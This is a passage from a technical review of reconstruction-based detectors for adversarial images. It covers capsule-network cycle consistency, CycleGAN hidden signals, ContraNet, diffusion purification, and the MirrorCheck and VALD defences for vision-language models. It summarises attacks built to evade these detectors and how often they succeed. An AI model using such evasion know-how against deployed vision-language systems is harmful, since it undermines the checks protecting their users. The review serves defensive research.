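CapsNet's undetected errors are at most 4.1% for every corruption and round to zero for nine of the 17. The contrast row is the best evidence for capsules, since both CNNs fail to flag a large share of their mistakes there. Blur is the hardest case for CapsNet, which fails to flag about 40% of the blurred images it misclassifies. The plain autoencoder of Yamaç and colleagues also missed blurred images, probably because they contain so little detail.

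Qin and colleagues conclude that their models "can almost always detect these distributional shifts". Their results don't establish that, because they leave out every image that the network classified correctly. A detector that flagged every image would therefore score a perfect 0.0 throughout the table. CapsNet correctly classifies 95.7% of the digits with a dotted line, but Qin and colleagues don't report how many of those it flags. The appendix marks flagged images with red boxes, but only for a handful of examples.

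Flagging a foggy but legible digit is correct if the detector is meant to warn that a camera has fogged up. If it is meant to catch attackers, every such flag is a false alarm, and the actual false positive rate in fog could be far above 5%. Warnings about corrupted images are especially useful for the capsule network, which misclassifies many of them. Mu and Gilmer tested the capsule model from DARCCC on their 15 corruptions, and it labelled 77.6% of the images correctly on average, compared with 91.2% for a simple CNN.

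Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, measured false alarms for one harmless change, random noise. They trained a separate variational autoencoder for each class and used the one for the predicted class to rebuild the input. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image has a larger reconstruction error than a randomly chosen clean one. This chance should be close to 1 for attacks and close to 0.5 for harmless noise.

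With noise of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST, the figure was 0.52, against 0.61 for MagNet's detector. The noise raised the classifier's error rate only from 2.2% to 2.3%, so the detector nearly always picked the autoencoder for the right class. The two methods were about equal on PGD attacks (0.97 and 0.98) and CW attacks (both about 0.98), but the class-conditional detector did better on an L2 version of FGSM (0.95 against 0.84). The noise result is encouraging, but this noise rarely changes the predicted label. Fog changes most of the predicted labels, and a detector of this kind will tend to flag an image whenever the label is wrong, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

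### Colour photographs and crowded scenes

The method uses L2 distance to measure how similar two images are. Frosst and colleagues warned that this would fail on photo datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because two images can look alike or show the same thing and still be far apart in L2. Qin and colleagues (2019) later attributed the poor SVHN results to the same problem.

If the decoder reproduces a 32 by 32 colour image perfectly except that every value is 0.1 too bright, the L2 error is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The two pictures would look the same to a person, but the error is about 18 times the average change of 0.30 that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier. Ordinary decoder errors can easily mask an attack of that size.

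Later tests on CIFAR-10 support this warning. Against PGD, the detector of Kalaria and colleagues scored 0.97 on MNIST but 0.78 on CIFAR-10, and against CW it scored 0.98 and 0.86. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (Deng, Rahman and Wright, 2020) tests the detector of Qin and colleagues on a different kind of attack, a conspicuous patch that covers 40% of the image, again with a 5% false positive rate. With a capsule network, the detector missed about 5% of the successful patches on MNIST, 16% on SVHN and 48% on CIFAR-10. With a CNN that used class grouping, it missed 35%, 74% and 76%. The MNIST figures rest on few images, since patches rarely fooled those networks, and the CIFAR-10 capsule network labelled only 68% of clean images correctly. Even so, with both kinds of network the detector missed a larger share of patches on colour images than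 on MNIST, although a person would spot them at once.

Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is limited by the content of the image, because the decoder receives the features of one class but has to rebuild everything in view. This works for a digit on blank paper. In a photograph of a dog in a kitchen, however, the features for "dog" contain no useful information about the cupboards, so the error will be large even if nobody has altered the picture. They call it "misguided" to attempt this on ImageNet. The problem may already affect SVHN, where some images show more than one digit of a house number.

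Qin and colleagues (2019) suggest looking for a better measure of similarity, which might help with the first limit. For the second, Qin and colleagues (2020) added background capsules, which belong to no class and always feed the decoder along with the winning capsule. The decoder can then draw the cupboards without needing information about them from the features for "dog". But the decoder uses the same background features for every class, so they can also carry information about the object, and the more they carry, the less the reconstruction depends on the predicted class.

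## Classifying the reconstruction again, and the training loss this check needs

A detector can avoid the weakness of L2 distance on colour photographs by classifying the reconstruction as well and comparing its label with the input's. A reconstruction that is slightly too bright then passes the check as long as it gets the same label. But the comparison is only useful if the classifier labels reconstructions of clean images reliably. Qin and colleagues (2020) had to add a term to the training loss to achieve this in their capsule network.

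### Comparing the classifier's probabilities

MagNet already contained a version of this check, which Meng and Chen added for attacks that barely raise the reconstruction error. They noticed that the classifier's probabilities for such an image could still be very different from those for its reconstruction. An attacker picks the perturbation for its effect on the classifier, so an autoencoder that removes only part of it may change the classifier's output a lot while hardly changing the pixels.

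Write P for the classifier's probabilities on the image and Q for those on the reconstruction. The detector measures the gap between them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · D(P ‖ M) + ½ · D(Q ‖ M)

Here M = ½ · (P + Q) is the average of the two, and D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ M) = Σ Pᵢ · ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

The divergence ranges from 0, when P and Q are identical, to ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and the classifier gives an image a 0.9 probability of being a cat. If it gives the reconstruction a probability of 0.8, the divergence is 0.01. If it gives the reconstruction 0.2, the divergence is 0.28. The detector flags the image if the divergence exceeds a threshold. The defender sets this threshold using clean images, as with reconstruction error.

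Softmax often gives the winning class a probability so close to 1, on both the image and the reconstruction, that the divergence almost vanishes. Suppose there are two classes, and the winner's score leads by 20 points on the image and by 10 on the reconstruction. Both probabilities are then above 0.9999, and the divergence is about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide all the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 10 the leads shrink to 2 and 1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to about 0.018. On CIFAR-10 they ran one detector with T = 10 and another with T = 40. Low temperatures worked better when an attack fooled the classifier by a narrow margin, and high temperatures worked better when the margin was wide.

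Later detectors kept the idea. The detector in *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) computes the squared reconstruction error and a divergence between the two sets of probabilities for each image, and uses both to decide whether the image is adversarial.

### Comparing only the labels

The cycle-consistency detector of Qin and colleagues ignores the probabilities and asks only whether the label has changed. It flags an input x if

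f(r(v)) ≠ f(x)

where r(v) is again the reconstruction from the winning capsule. The network runs once on the input, which produces both a label and a reconstruction, and then again on the reconstruction.

This detector catches the attacked 4 from their example, which the network labels "3" although it labels the reconstruction "4". The network labels both the clean 4 and its reconstruction "4", so the detector passes the clean image. Qin's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, includes the same experiments and gives the reconstruction errors for this example. The capsule for 4 reconstructs the clean image with an L2 error of 4. On the attacked image, the winning capsule for 3 has an error of 10 and the capsule for 4 has an error of 9, so the local best detector would also flag this image, but only narrowly.

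The background capsules probably explain part of why a decoder working from the capsule for 3 can draw something like a 4. The CIFAR-10 network has 25 capsules of eight numbers each. Ten belong to the classes and 15 to the background, so the decoder works from eight numbers that describe the winning class and 120 that do not depend on which class wins. (In the SVHN network, each capsule has four numbers, so the counts are 4 and 60.) The reconstruction can therefore follow the content of the picture even when the label is wrong. Qin and colleagues observe that the reconstruction of an attacked image often looks blurry or closer to the clean image, and either can change the label the reconstruction receives.

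If an attack makes the network label a 4 as "3" and the decoder then draws a perfect 3, the cycle-consistency detector misses the attack because the input and its reconstruction get the same label. The reconstruction would be far from the input, though, so the global threshold detector should catch it. Qin and colleagues run the cycle-consistency detector together with the global threshold and local best detectors, and flag an image if any of them does. On SVHN, the cycle-consistency detector was the most effective of the three at low false positive rates against standard EAD, CW and PGD attacks.

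### A third of clean images flagged

On clean images, every change of label is a false alarm. For N clean images, the false positive rate is simply

FPR = (1/N) · Σ [f(r(vᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

This formula does not use the true labels, so a defender can measure the rate on unlabelled clean pictures. But, like the local best detector, this check has no threshold to adjust, so if a network often gives its reconstructions a different label from the original pictures, the owner has to change the network to reduce the false alarms.

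Qin and colleagues trained a second capsule network with the same architecture but without the extra loss term. On this network, the cycle-consistency detector flagged 33.46% of the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images, so they concluded that the detector is unsuitable for such a network. The sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, although another training run might give a somewhat different figure.

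Some of these flags may have been useful, because the classifier also mislabels some clean images, but those images cannot account for most of the flags. Qin and colleagues do not report the accuracy of this second network. If it matched the 92.6% of their main one, it mislabelled 7.4% of the clean images, so at least 26.1% of all clean images were flagged even though the network had labelled them correctly.

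Under the same assumption, the classifier must have mislabelled at least that 26.1% of the reconstructions, so its accuracy on them was at most 73.9%. It was also at least 59.1%, because 92.6% of the original labels were right and at most 33.46% of the images changed label.

### Why the labels change

The likely cause is blur. A decoder that minimises squared error does best by outputting the average of all the images that fit its input. Suppose a pixel lies on a striped pattern and, given the decoder's input, is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If the decoder outputs black or white, it is wrong half the time and its average squared error is 0.5. If it outputs mid-grey, the squared error is always 0.25, so grey is better even though no real stripe is grey. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the decoder has only 128 numbers to rebuild it from, so it must average over much of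 the fine detail, such as fur, feathers and sharp edges.

The classifier was trained on sharp photographs. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) attributed much of the accuracy that networks lose on blurred photographs to training on sharp ones, rather than to missing information. Three more passes through a training set that mixed blurred and sharp images restored most of the lost accuracy. Many of the 3,346 flagged reconstructions may therefore still have contained enough information to identify the object.

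Some classifiers label such reconstructions far less accurately than others. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, trained CIFAR-10 autoencoders with a bottleneck of 40 numbers. When they used squared error as the training loss, a simple CNN labelled about 60% of the reconstructed attack images correctly. ResNet-56, a much deeper network, labelled only about 16% correctly, although it was more accurate on clean images (93.2% against 80.2%).

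ResNet-56 scored between 16.2% and 16.6% against CW, an L1 attack called SLIDE, and FGSM at three different strengths. The more likely explanation is that it could not recognise the reconstructions at all, whether or not the originals had been attacked. Vacanti and Van Looveren argue instead that an autoencoder of this kind reproduces the attacker's perturbation along with the image, but if that were the main problem, the scores should depend on the attack.

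MagNet hardly had this problem. Meng and Chen tested eight CIFAR-10 autoencoders with high-capacity hidden layers. Classifying the reconstructions of clean images instead of the originals lowered accuracy only from 90.6% to between 88.7% and 89.3%. But high capacity also lets an autoencoder copy the adversarial perturbation into its reconstruction.

### The cycle-consistency loss

Qin and colleagues kept the bottleneck and trained the network to label its own reconstructions consistently. Their cycle-consistency loss is

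ℓ_cyc = ℓ_net(f(r(v)), f(x))

where ℓ_net is the cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives, on the reconstruction, to the label it gave the input. If the network labels a photograph "cat" and then gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the reconstruction, the loss is 0.11. If the probability is only 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

The full training loss has three parts:

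L = L_margin + L_rec + 0.0005 · ℓ_cyc

L_margin trains the classifier by penalising the correct class's capsule if its vector is too short and the other class capsules if theirs are too long. L_rec is the reconstruction loss, based on L2 distance. Qin and colleagues chose the weight of 0.0005 by experiment. It reduces a loss of 2.3 to about 0.001, but the new term may still have a large effect on the decoder, because L_margin does not depend on the decoder and L_rec is the only other term that trains it.

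The loss rewards the network for giving an image and its reconstruction the same label, even when that label is wrong. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the loss pushes the label of the reconstruction towards "dog" as well. Training with this loss should therefore also remove some of the useful warnings about ordinary mistakes.

What the loss changes depends on which weights it is allowed to update. Its gradient runs backwards from the second label through the classifier, then through the reconstruction into the decoder, and from there into the capsules and the classifier's first run. This leaves three possibilities:

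- If only the decoder's weights change, the decoder learns to draw images that the existing classifier labels as intended.
- If only the classifier's weights change, it learns to label the blurry images that the decoder already draws.
- If both change, the two can adapt to each other.

Qin and colleagues do not say which they used. They describe the aim as making reconstructions more typical of their class, which suggests the decoder. But in their diagram the reconstruction goes back into the classification network, and ordinary training would update both parts unless they deliberately blocked updates to one.

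Evidence from other systems suggests that either part could reduce the false alarms by itself. The experiments with blurred photographs changed only the classifier. Vacanti and Van Looveren instead froze the classifier and trained the autoencoder to minimise the KL divergence between the classifier's probabilities on the image and on the reconstruction, with no penalty for pixel differences. The table compares the two kinds of training. The last two columns give accuracy on CW-attacked images after reconstruction, and all figures are percentages.

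| Dataset and classifier | Clean images | Trained on squared error | Trained to match probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10, simple CNN | 80.2 | 60.2 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.2 | 16.5 | 80.5 |

The choice of loss makes almost no difference on the two greyscale datasets, since even a small autoencoder can reconstruct a digit or a shirt clearly enough. It makes a large difference on CIFAR-10, especially for the deeper classifier.

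Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a related task in *Denoised Smoothing*. They placed a denoiser, a network that removes random noise, in front of a fixed classifier to achieve certified accuracy, the share of images for which they could guarantee a correct label under any perturbation up to a given size. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher when they trained the denoiser to preserve the classifier's labels than when they trained it on squared error.

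### What the ablation leaves open

The 33.46% false positive rate comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to find out what it contributes. Here the component was the cycle-consistency loss. Neither Qin and colleagues' paper nor Qin's thesis gives the matching figure for the network trained with the loss, but an upper limit follows from a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which they ran all three detectors together at a false positive rate of 5%. Any clean image that the cycle-consistency detector flags counts towards that 5%, so the detector can't have flagged more than 5% of clean images by itself. The loss therefore removed at least 85% of the detector's false alarms.

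That is a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't show whether it came from better reconstructions or from a classifier more used to blurry ones. Qin and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training one network in which the loss updates only the decoder and another in which it updates only the classifier. The answer matters to anyone who wants to add the check to an existing classifier without retraining it, because they could train only the decoder.

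The ablation also gives weaker evidence about detection than about false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that the network trained with the loss did better under an attack aimed at the detectors. But they tested that network with all three detectors, and the network trained without the loss with only the global threshold and local best detectors, because the remaining detector would have flagged a third of clean images on it. The better result could come from the extra detector, better reconstructions, or both. Testing the network trained with the loss using only the two older detectors would have helped to separate these explanations.

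A remedy that didn't require retraining might also have worked. Some of the 3,346 label changes may have been near ties, where the classifier gave, for example, "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.46 on the image and the reverse on the reconstruction. A detector like MagNet's, which measures how far the probabilities moved, would not flag such small shifts, and its threshold could be set for a 5% false positive rate. Qin and colleagues do not report this comparison. They also do not give the accuracy of the network trained without the loss, so it is unclear whether the loss reduced accuracy on clean images.

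### Could the reconstruction carry a hidden label?

A detector can have a low false positive rate and still miss every attack. Because of the mask, the decoder's input reveals the winning class. In principle, training could produce a decoder that adds a faint pattern to every reconstruction so that the classifier outputs that class, whatever the picture looks like. The cycle-consistency loss would then be close to zero, and the detector would flag no clean images. But a 4 altered so that the classifier labels it "3" would also get the pattern for 3, and the detector would miss it, as it would every other attack.

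The reconstruction loss would do little to prevent this. If a reconstruction already has an error of 4, adding an unrelated pattern with an L2 size of 0.30, the average that Carlini and Wagner needed on CIFAR-10, raises the error only to about 4.01. A pattern that works for every image of a class would have to be stronger than one made for a single image, and the capsule network may be harder to fool, but even a much stronger pattern would add little to the error.

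Training has produced hidden signals of this kind in another system. CycleGAN is a pair of networks that translate between two kinds of picture, for example from aerial photographs to street maps and back. Two further networks, the discriminators, push the results to look realistic. CycleGAN also has a loss called cycle consistency, but it compares pixels and not labels. With F for the network that turns a photograph x into a map and G for the one that turns a map y into a photograph, *StegoGAN* (2024) gives it as the average of

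‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found that CycleGAN could turn a photograph into a street map and then accurately recover the photograph, even though a street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, yet the dots reappeared in the right places when the second network turned the map back into a photograph. The map contained the missing details as a faint, fine-grained pattern. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256 was enough to ruin the recovered photograph, and so was ordinary JPEG compression of the map.

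Both networks contributed to this. Chu and colleagues took arbitrary maps and searched for small changes that would make the second network produce a photograph of their choice. The changes needed became smaller during training because the second network grew more sensitive to faint patterns, which helped lower the shared loss. Something similar could happen in the capsule model if the cycle-consistency loss updates both the decoder and the classifier, and it would also make the classifier easier to attack. Chu and colleagues warn that the risk applies to any loss that passes the output of one network through another.

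Later researchers found the problem hard to remove. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) reports hidden signals in CycleGAN and two other translation systems. The signals appeared even in translations between two animated actors performing the same movements, where the output has room for everything in the input. Adding random noise to the translated image during training helped, reducing CycleGAN's sensitivity to noise on the actors from 6.5 to 1.1 on the paper's scale.

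Bashkirova and colleagues also devised a test for hidden signals. They had CycleGAN turn frames from a driving game into colour-coded maps of roads, cars and buildings, then replaced every colour with the nearest one used in real maps of this kind. This removes any faint pattern but leaves the visible map intact. The rounding increased the error of the frames recovered from the maps by 27.4 for the original CycleGAN and by 9.2 for the version trained with noise.

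Other remedies had mixed results. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) tried flipping, shifting and recolouring the images between the two networks, but the hidden signal survived all of these. Adding noise weakened the signal, but the edited faces lacked detail. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) filtered fine patterns out of generated microscope images, which improved a later step that located cell nuclei.

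Unlike CycleGAN, the capsule model ends with a classifier, and the reconstruction only has to preserve the label. Two studies with frozen classifiers come closer to this setup. In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) adjusted the decoder of an autoencoder until a given classifier did well on its reconstructions of ImageNet photographs. The decoder they tuned for AlexNet, an early deep network, gave the images a pink tint and a fine checkerboard texture. AlexNet labelled 56.1% of these reconstructions correctly, slightly more than the 55.0% it achieved on the originals. The accuracy of two stronger networks fell on the same reconstructions, from 71.4% to 1.0% for VGG-16 and from 74.0% to 9.3% for ResNet-50.

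A fourth network, Inception v3, still labelled 53.8% of the pictures correctly, so they had not lost their content. The decoder had apparently adapted to peculiarities of AlexNet that reduced some other networks' accuracy. But when Palacio and colleagues tuned the decoder for VGG-16, the three other networks lost less than four percentage points of accuracy compared with the originals.

The CIFAR-10 reconstructions from Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoders look like noise at first glance, but the classifier usually labels them correctly. The capsule network's reconstructions should stay closer to recognisable pictures, because its training loss penalises looking different from the input and the autoencoders' loss did not.

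Although its reconstructions looked strange, that detector still gave a CW-attacked image a higher score than a clean one about 93% of the time with ResNet-56. This is probably because the autoencoder has its own encoder and never receives the classifier's label. It has to work out the class from the pixels, which makes it a partly independent check on the classifier. The capsule decoder starts from the classifier's own features, with the winning class already marked, so its reconstruction could repeat a wrong label.

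The capsule model might hide a label in its reconstructions, but none of this shows that it does. If every reconstruction carried a pattern for the winning class, the cycle-consistency detector would catch nothing, yet on SVHN it was the best of the three detectors against standard attacks. A weaker signal could still let some attacks through, and Qin and colleagues published separate results for each detector only on SVHN, not on CIFAR-10, where the 33.46% figure comes from.

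An easy and direct test would be to add slight noise to the reconstructions of clean images, or compress them as JPEG files, before classifying them again. If the false positive rate rose from below 5% back towards 33%, while the same treatment hardly affected the labels of the original photographs, the agreement probably depended on faint patterns. A second test would be to label the reconstructions with a separately trained classifier, since a pattern that influences one network often fails to influence another. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports such a test.

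## Diffusion and text-to-image models as the reconstructor

Later detectors replace the capsule network's small decoder with larger generators trained separately from the classifier, often models that generate realistic images from noise or text. They still use the same two signals, reconstruction error and a change in a model's output. Separate training makes it unlikely that the generator and the classifier share a hidden code like CycleGAN's. But it also means that the generator hasn't learned to preserve the classifier's labels, which the capsule network learned to do through the cycle-consistency loss.

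### Regenerating the image from the predicted label

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*, gave the predicted label directly to a generator. Their detector, ContraNet, works as follows:

1. The classifier gives the input x a label y.
2. An encoder reduces x to a list of features z, intended to capture low-level properties such as colour and texture.
3. A generator draws a new image x′ = G(z, y).
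4. A trained comparison network scores whether x and x′ match, a fixed formula called SSIM measures how alike they look, and another network scores how realistic x′ is for the label y. The detector flags the input if any of the three scores is bad enough.

In one example, an attack makes a classifier label a "vehicles over 3.5t" road sign as an 80 km/h speed limit. The generator then draws a speed limit sign, which doesn't match the input.

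This only works if the generator follows the label when the label and the image disagree. The capsule decoder had no training on such disagreements. *MixDefense* (2021), which describes an earlier ContraNet, treats this lack of training as an advantage, because a generator trained only on correctly labelled images should reconstruct a mismatched pair badly. The 2022 version also pairs clean images with wrong labels during training, so that the comparison network learns to recognise the resulting reconstructions. Yang and colleagues added PGD images to that network's training set, so PGD is an easier test for ContraNet than for a detector trained only on clean images.

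*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) uses a different kind of generator, PixelCNN. It keeps the first few pixels of the input and generates the rest one at a time, each based on the earlier pixels and the predicted label. If the label is wrong, the completed picture should differ from the original.

Yang and colleagues tested ContraNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. The table shows undetected rates in percent, first at a false positive rate of 5% and then at 3%.

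| Attack | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.4 / 5.0 | 9.4 / 18.4 |
| CW | 0.3 / 0.3 | 1.0 / 2.4 | 10.5 / 21.7 |
| EAD | 5.5 / 6.9 | 1.4 / 3.6 | 13.5 / 25.9 |

In the same test on CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, MagNet missed 25.9% of PGD attacks and 17.2% of CW attacks, so the stronger generator helps. But reducing ContraNet's false positive rate from 5% to 3% roughly doubles the number of attacks it misses.

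The clean images that ContraNet flagged tended to be degraded and hard even for people to recognize. Many of the CW images it missed looked somewhat like the class the attack had made the classifier predict, which is close to what Qin and colleagues call deflection.

Yang and colleagues also tried defence-aware attacks on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, an attack aimed at all of ContraNet's parts went undetected 36.3% of the time. Aiming only at the comparison network raised the rate to 61.9%. When they replaced the classifier with an adversarially trained one, the rate fell to about 10%.

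The detector needs about 17 times as much computation as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protects (4.65 billion operations per image compared with 0.27 billion), although some adversarially trained classifiers need far more than the two combined.

### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model can rebuild an image without being given a label. As *NADD* (2026) explains, such a model has two processes: one repeatedly adds random noise to an image, and the other uses a trained network to remove it. A detector can use them like this:

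1. Mix the input x with random noise n to get a · x + b · n, where a² + b² = 1. A larger b means more noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise, which produces a new image.
3. Measure what changed, for example the pixels, the classifier's label or how well the image matches an accompanying text.
4. Flag the input if the change exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

The noise is meant to mask the attacker's perturbation. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about three times as large in L2 distance as the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255. The diffusion model then replaces what the noise destroyed with details typical of its training images, which are unlikely to include the perturbation.

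Many systems skip the last two steps and classify the denoised image, an approach researchers call purification. A detector called CIDER instead compares how well an image matches a text before and after denoising, and flags the image if the difference is large.

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) compared CIDER with its own detector on seven vision-language models, which take an image and produce text about it. CIDER scored between 77% and 87% across 12 combinations of model and attack. DiffPure, a purification method adapted for the comparison, scored between 62% and 83%. These scores don't separate misses from false alarms, so they don't show CIDER's false positive rate.

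### Clean images that still change label

The amount of noise strongly affects how often a clean image changes label. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that a classifier labelled 94.89% of clean images correctly before denoising, 95.54% after light noise and denoising, and 80.60% after heavy noise and denoising.

Those figures bound the false positive rate of a cycle-consistency detector built from the same parts. With heavy noise, at least 14.3% of the images must have gone from a correct label to a wrong one (94.89 minus 80.60). At least 75.5% had the correct label both times, so the false positive rate would lie between 14.3% and 24.5%. That is lower than the 33.46% for the capsule network without its extra loss, though the classifiers and test images differ. With light noise, the same reasoning gives a rate between 0.7% and 9.6%.

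Light noise offers little protection against an attacker who plans for it. When an attack took the light denoising into account, the classifier labelled only 0.1% of the denoised images correctly. A cycle-consistency detector would miss any of these images that had the same wrong label before and after denoising. With heavy denoising, accuracy was 75.2% under one attack that took the denoising into account half of the time, not far below the accuracy on clean images.

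Random noise makes attacks harder to build, but the standard countermeasure is to average the gradient over many random samples. *NADD* notes that this can improve PGD's success rate against randomised defences.

*Divide and Conquer* (2025) varies the amount of noise across the image according to the classifier's attention to each region, rather than using light or heavy noise throughout. It aims to remove the perturbation while keeping the content, but it was designed for purification, not detection.

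Training the reconstructor separately does not by itself stop clean images from changing label. A diffusion model can avoid the blur of a small decoder, but after heavy noise it has to generate new detail, which may belong to another class.

ContraNet avoids the problem by not classifying the reconstruction. Yang and colleagues noticed that generated images differ slightly from real ones, so their comparison network has two feature extractors, one trained on real images and one on generated images. This resembles retraining a classifier on blurry pictures, except that the protected classifier stays unchanged. ContraNet's thresholds are adjustable, so its owner can hold the false positive rate at 5%. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the remaining reconstruction errors then make attacks harder to detect.

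### Captioning an image and drawing it from the caption

Fares and colleagues' detector, MirrorCheck, replaces the label with a sentence:

1. The vision-language model under protection writes a caption t for the input x.
2. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new image x′ from t alone.
3. An image encoder turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content. Most of the encoders are versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text.
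4. The detector computes the cosine similarity of the embeddings z and z′ and flags the input if it falls below a threshold:

S = (z · z′) / (‖z‖ · ‖z′‖)

If an attack makes the model caption a photograph of a dog as "a red fire hydrant", the text-to-image model draws a fire hydrant, and the similarity between the two images drops. Comparing embeddings is less strict about layout than L2 distance because two pictures of dogs can score high even if the dogs are in different places.

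The protected model, the text-to-image model and the encoders can all come ready-made, but they have to work well together. With one CLIP encoder, clean images captioned by the model UniDiffuser had an average similarity of 0.72 to their regenerated versions, while images from an attack that transfers from another model averaged 0.41. With a different CLIP encoder, the attacked images averaged 0.81, higher than the 0.75 for clean ones. The attacker probably used this second encoder to build the attack, a problem Fares and colleagues warn about. They therefore average the similarity over several encoders.

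Averaging five encoders, MirrorCheck caught 87.0% of these attacks on UniDiffuser with a false positive rate of 13.0%. On Img2Prompt, it caught 83.4% with a false positive rate of 16.7%. For individual encoders, the false positive rate was mostly between 8% and 24%, above the 5% allowed in the tests of capsule networks.

Even these rates may overstate how well the detector works. Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the share of attacks caught and the share of clean images flagged, which requires examples of attacks. The false positive rate for a given model and encoder also changes from one attack to another, which suggests that they set a new threshold for each attack. A defender wouldn't know in advance which attack's threshold to use.

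A randomised version picks the text-to-image model and the encoders at random for each input and adds slight noise to the encoders' weights. In tests with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its accuracy reached 99% for one attack on the captioning model BLIP-2 but stayed between 62% and 67% for MiniGPT-4.

Fares and colleagues also applied the method to two ordinary classifiers, using the predicted class as the text prompt, with accuracy between 72% and 86%. Unlike ContraNet, this version gives the generator no features from the input image, so it has to compare that image with a generic picture of the predicted class.

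Fares and colleagues tried two defence-aware attacks on the randomised detector. In the first, its accuracy exceeded 98% with seven or more encoders, but the test used only ten image-target pairs. In the second, the attacker knew every encoder that the defender used, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 85%. They say that accuracy "remains high", which seems inconsistent with the lower figures. But the attacks did become less effective at making the model produce the caption the attacker wanted. The average similarity between the wanted and produced captions fell from 0.73 for an ordinary attack to between 0.60 and 0.67.

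The full check takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card. Cutting the text-to-image model from 50 steps to 10 reduces this to 1.2 seconds, with a small loss in detection.

### What a caption leaves out

A caption is a much tighter bottleneck than the feature lists of most autoencoders, so it cannot carry a faint pixel pattern from the input to the new image. But it also loses most of the legitimate content. "A dog on a sofa" does not specify the breed, the colour of the sofa or the camera angle, so the text-to-image model has to fill in these details.

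Even a correct caption can therefore lead to a picture quite unlike the original, and a vague or mistaken one makes this more likely. In Fares and colleagues' tests with one encoder, the similarity between clean images captioned by UniDiffuser and their regenerated versions ranged from 0.24 to 0.93, while the highest score for an attacked image was 0.87. Because these ranges overlap, any threshold will miss some attacks or flag some clean images.

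*Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (Cui, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop to grade captions. Its score combines differences in pixels, overall content, objects and positions between the original image and one generated from the caption. On several public collections of human ratings, the score agreed with people's judgements better than the existing measures it was compared with. This sensitivity to caption quality is a problem for detecting attacks, because the score also falls when the captioning model describes an unattacked image poorly.

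The MirrorCheck results fit this explanation. With the same encoder and type of attack, Img2Prompt had a lower average similarity on clean images than UniDiffuser (0.65 against 0.72) and a higher false positive rate (16.0% against 8.5%). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only a few models and they differ in other ways.

Lossy captions probably also cause missed attacks. A threshold low enough to allow a sofa of the wrong colour may also allow an attack that changes only a small but important detail, such as the number on a road sign.

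### Comparing the captions of altered copies

It is possible to keep the comparison and drop the generator. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, make ten altered copies of each image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and compressing. These changes should leave the content of a clean image alone but disturb a carefully tuned perturbation. (Feature squeezing used the same idea for classifiers.) VALD then applies up to three steps:

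1. The model's vision encoder computes embeddings for the original and the copies. If their average similarity is above a threshold, VALD treats the image as clean and returns the ordinary caption. The threshold allows 5% false positives on clean images.
2. Otherwise, the vision-language model captions the original and all ten copies. VALD compares the captions and clears the image if they agree closely enough.
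3. If they don't, a larger language model combines the captions into one, keeping what most of them have in common.

In the second step, VALD computes the cosine similarity Sᵢₖ between every two captions. It then divides each caption's similarities by their total to get a distribution Qᵢ, and computes the KL divergence D(Qᵢ ‖ Qⱼ) for every pair. If one caption describes a fire hydrant and the other ten describe a dog with a frisbee, the first will have a very different distribution from the rest. VALD flags the image if any divergence exceeds a second threshold.

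Kadvil and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs from the public collection MS-COCO, with three small vision-language models and three attacks. The final false positive rates were 4.0%, 4.6% and 7.0%. The 7.0% rate, for Qwen3-VL, was above the 5% target even after the second step, which uses captions to clear flagged images. That step cleared only about 0.5% to 1% of clean images, so the method relies mostly on the embeddings. VALD caught at least 95.5% of attacks in every combination of model and attack except one, where it caught 91.2%. They also measured caption quality on 100 images from a second collection, Flickr8k.

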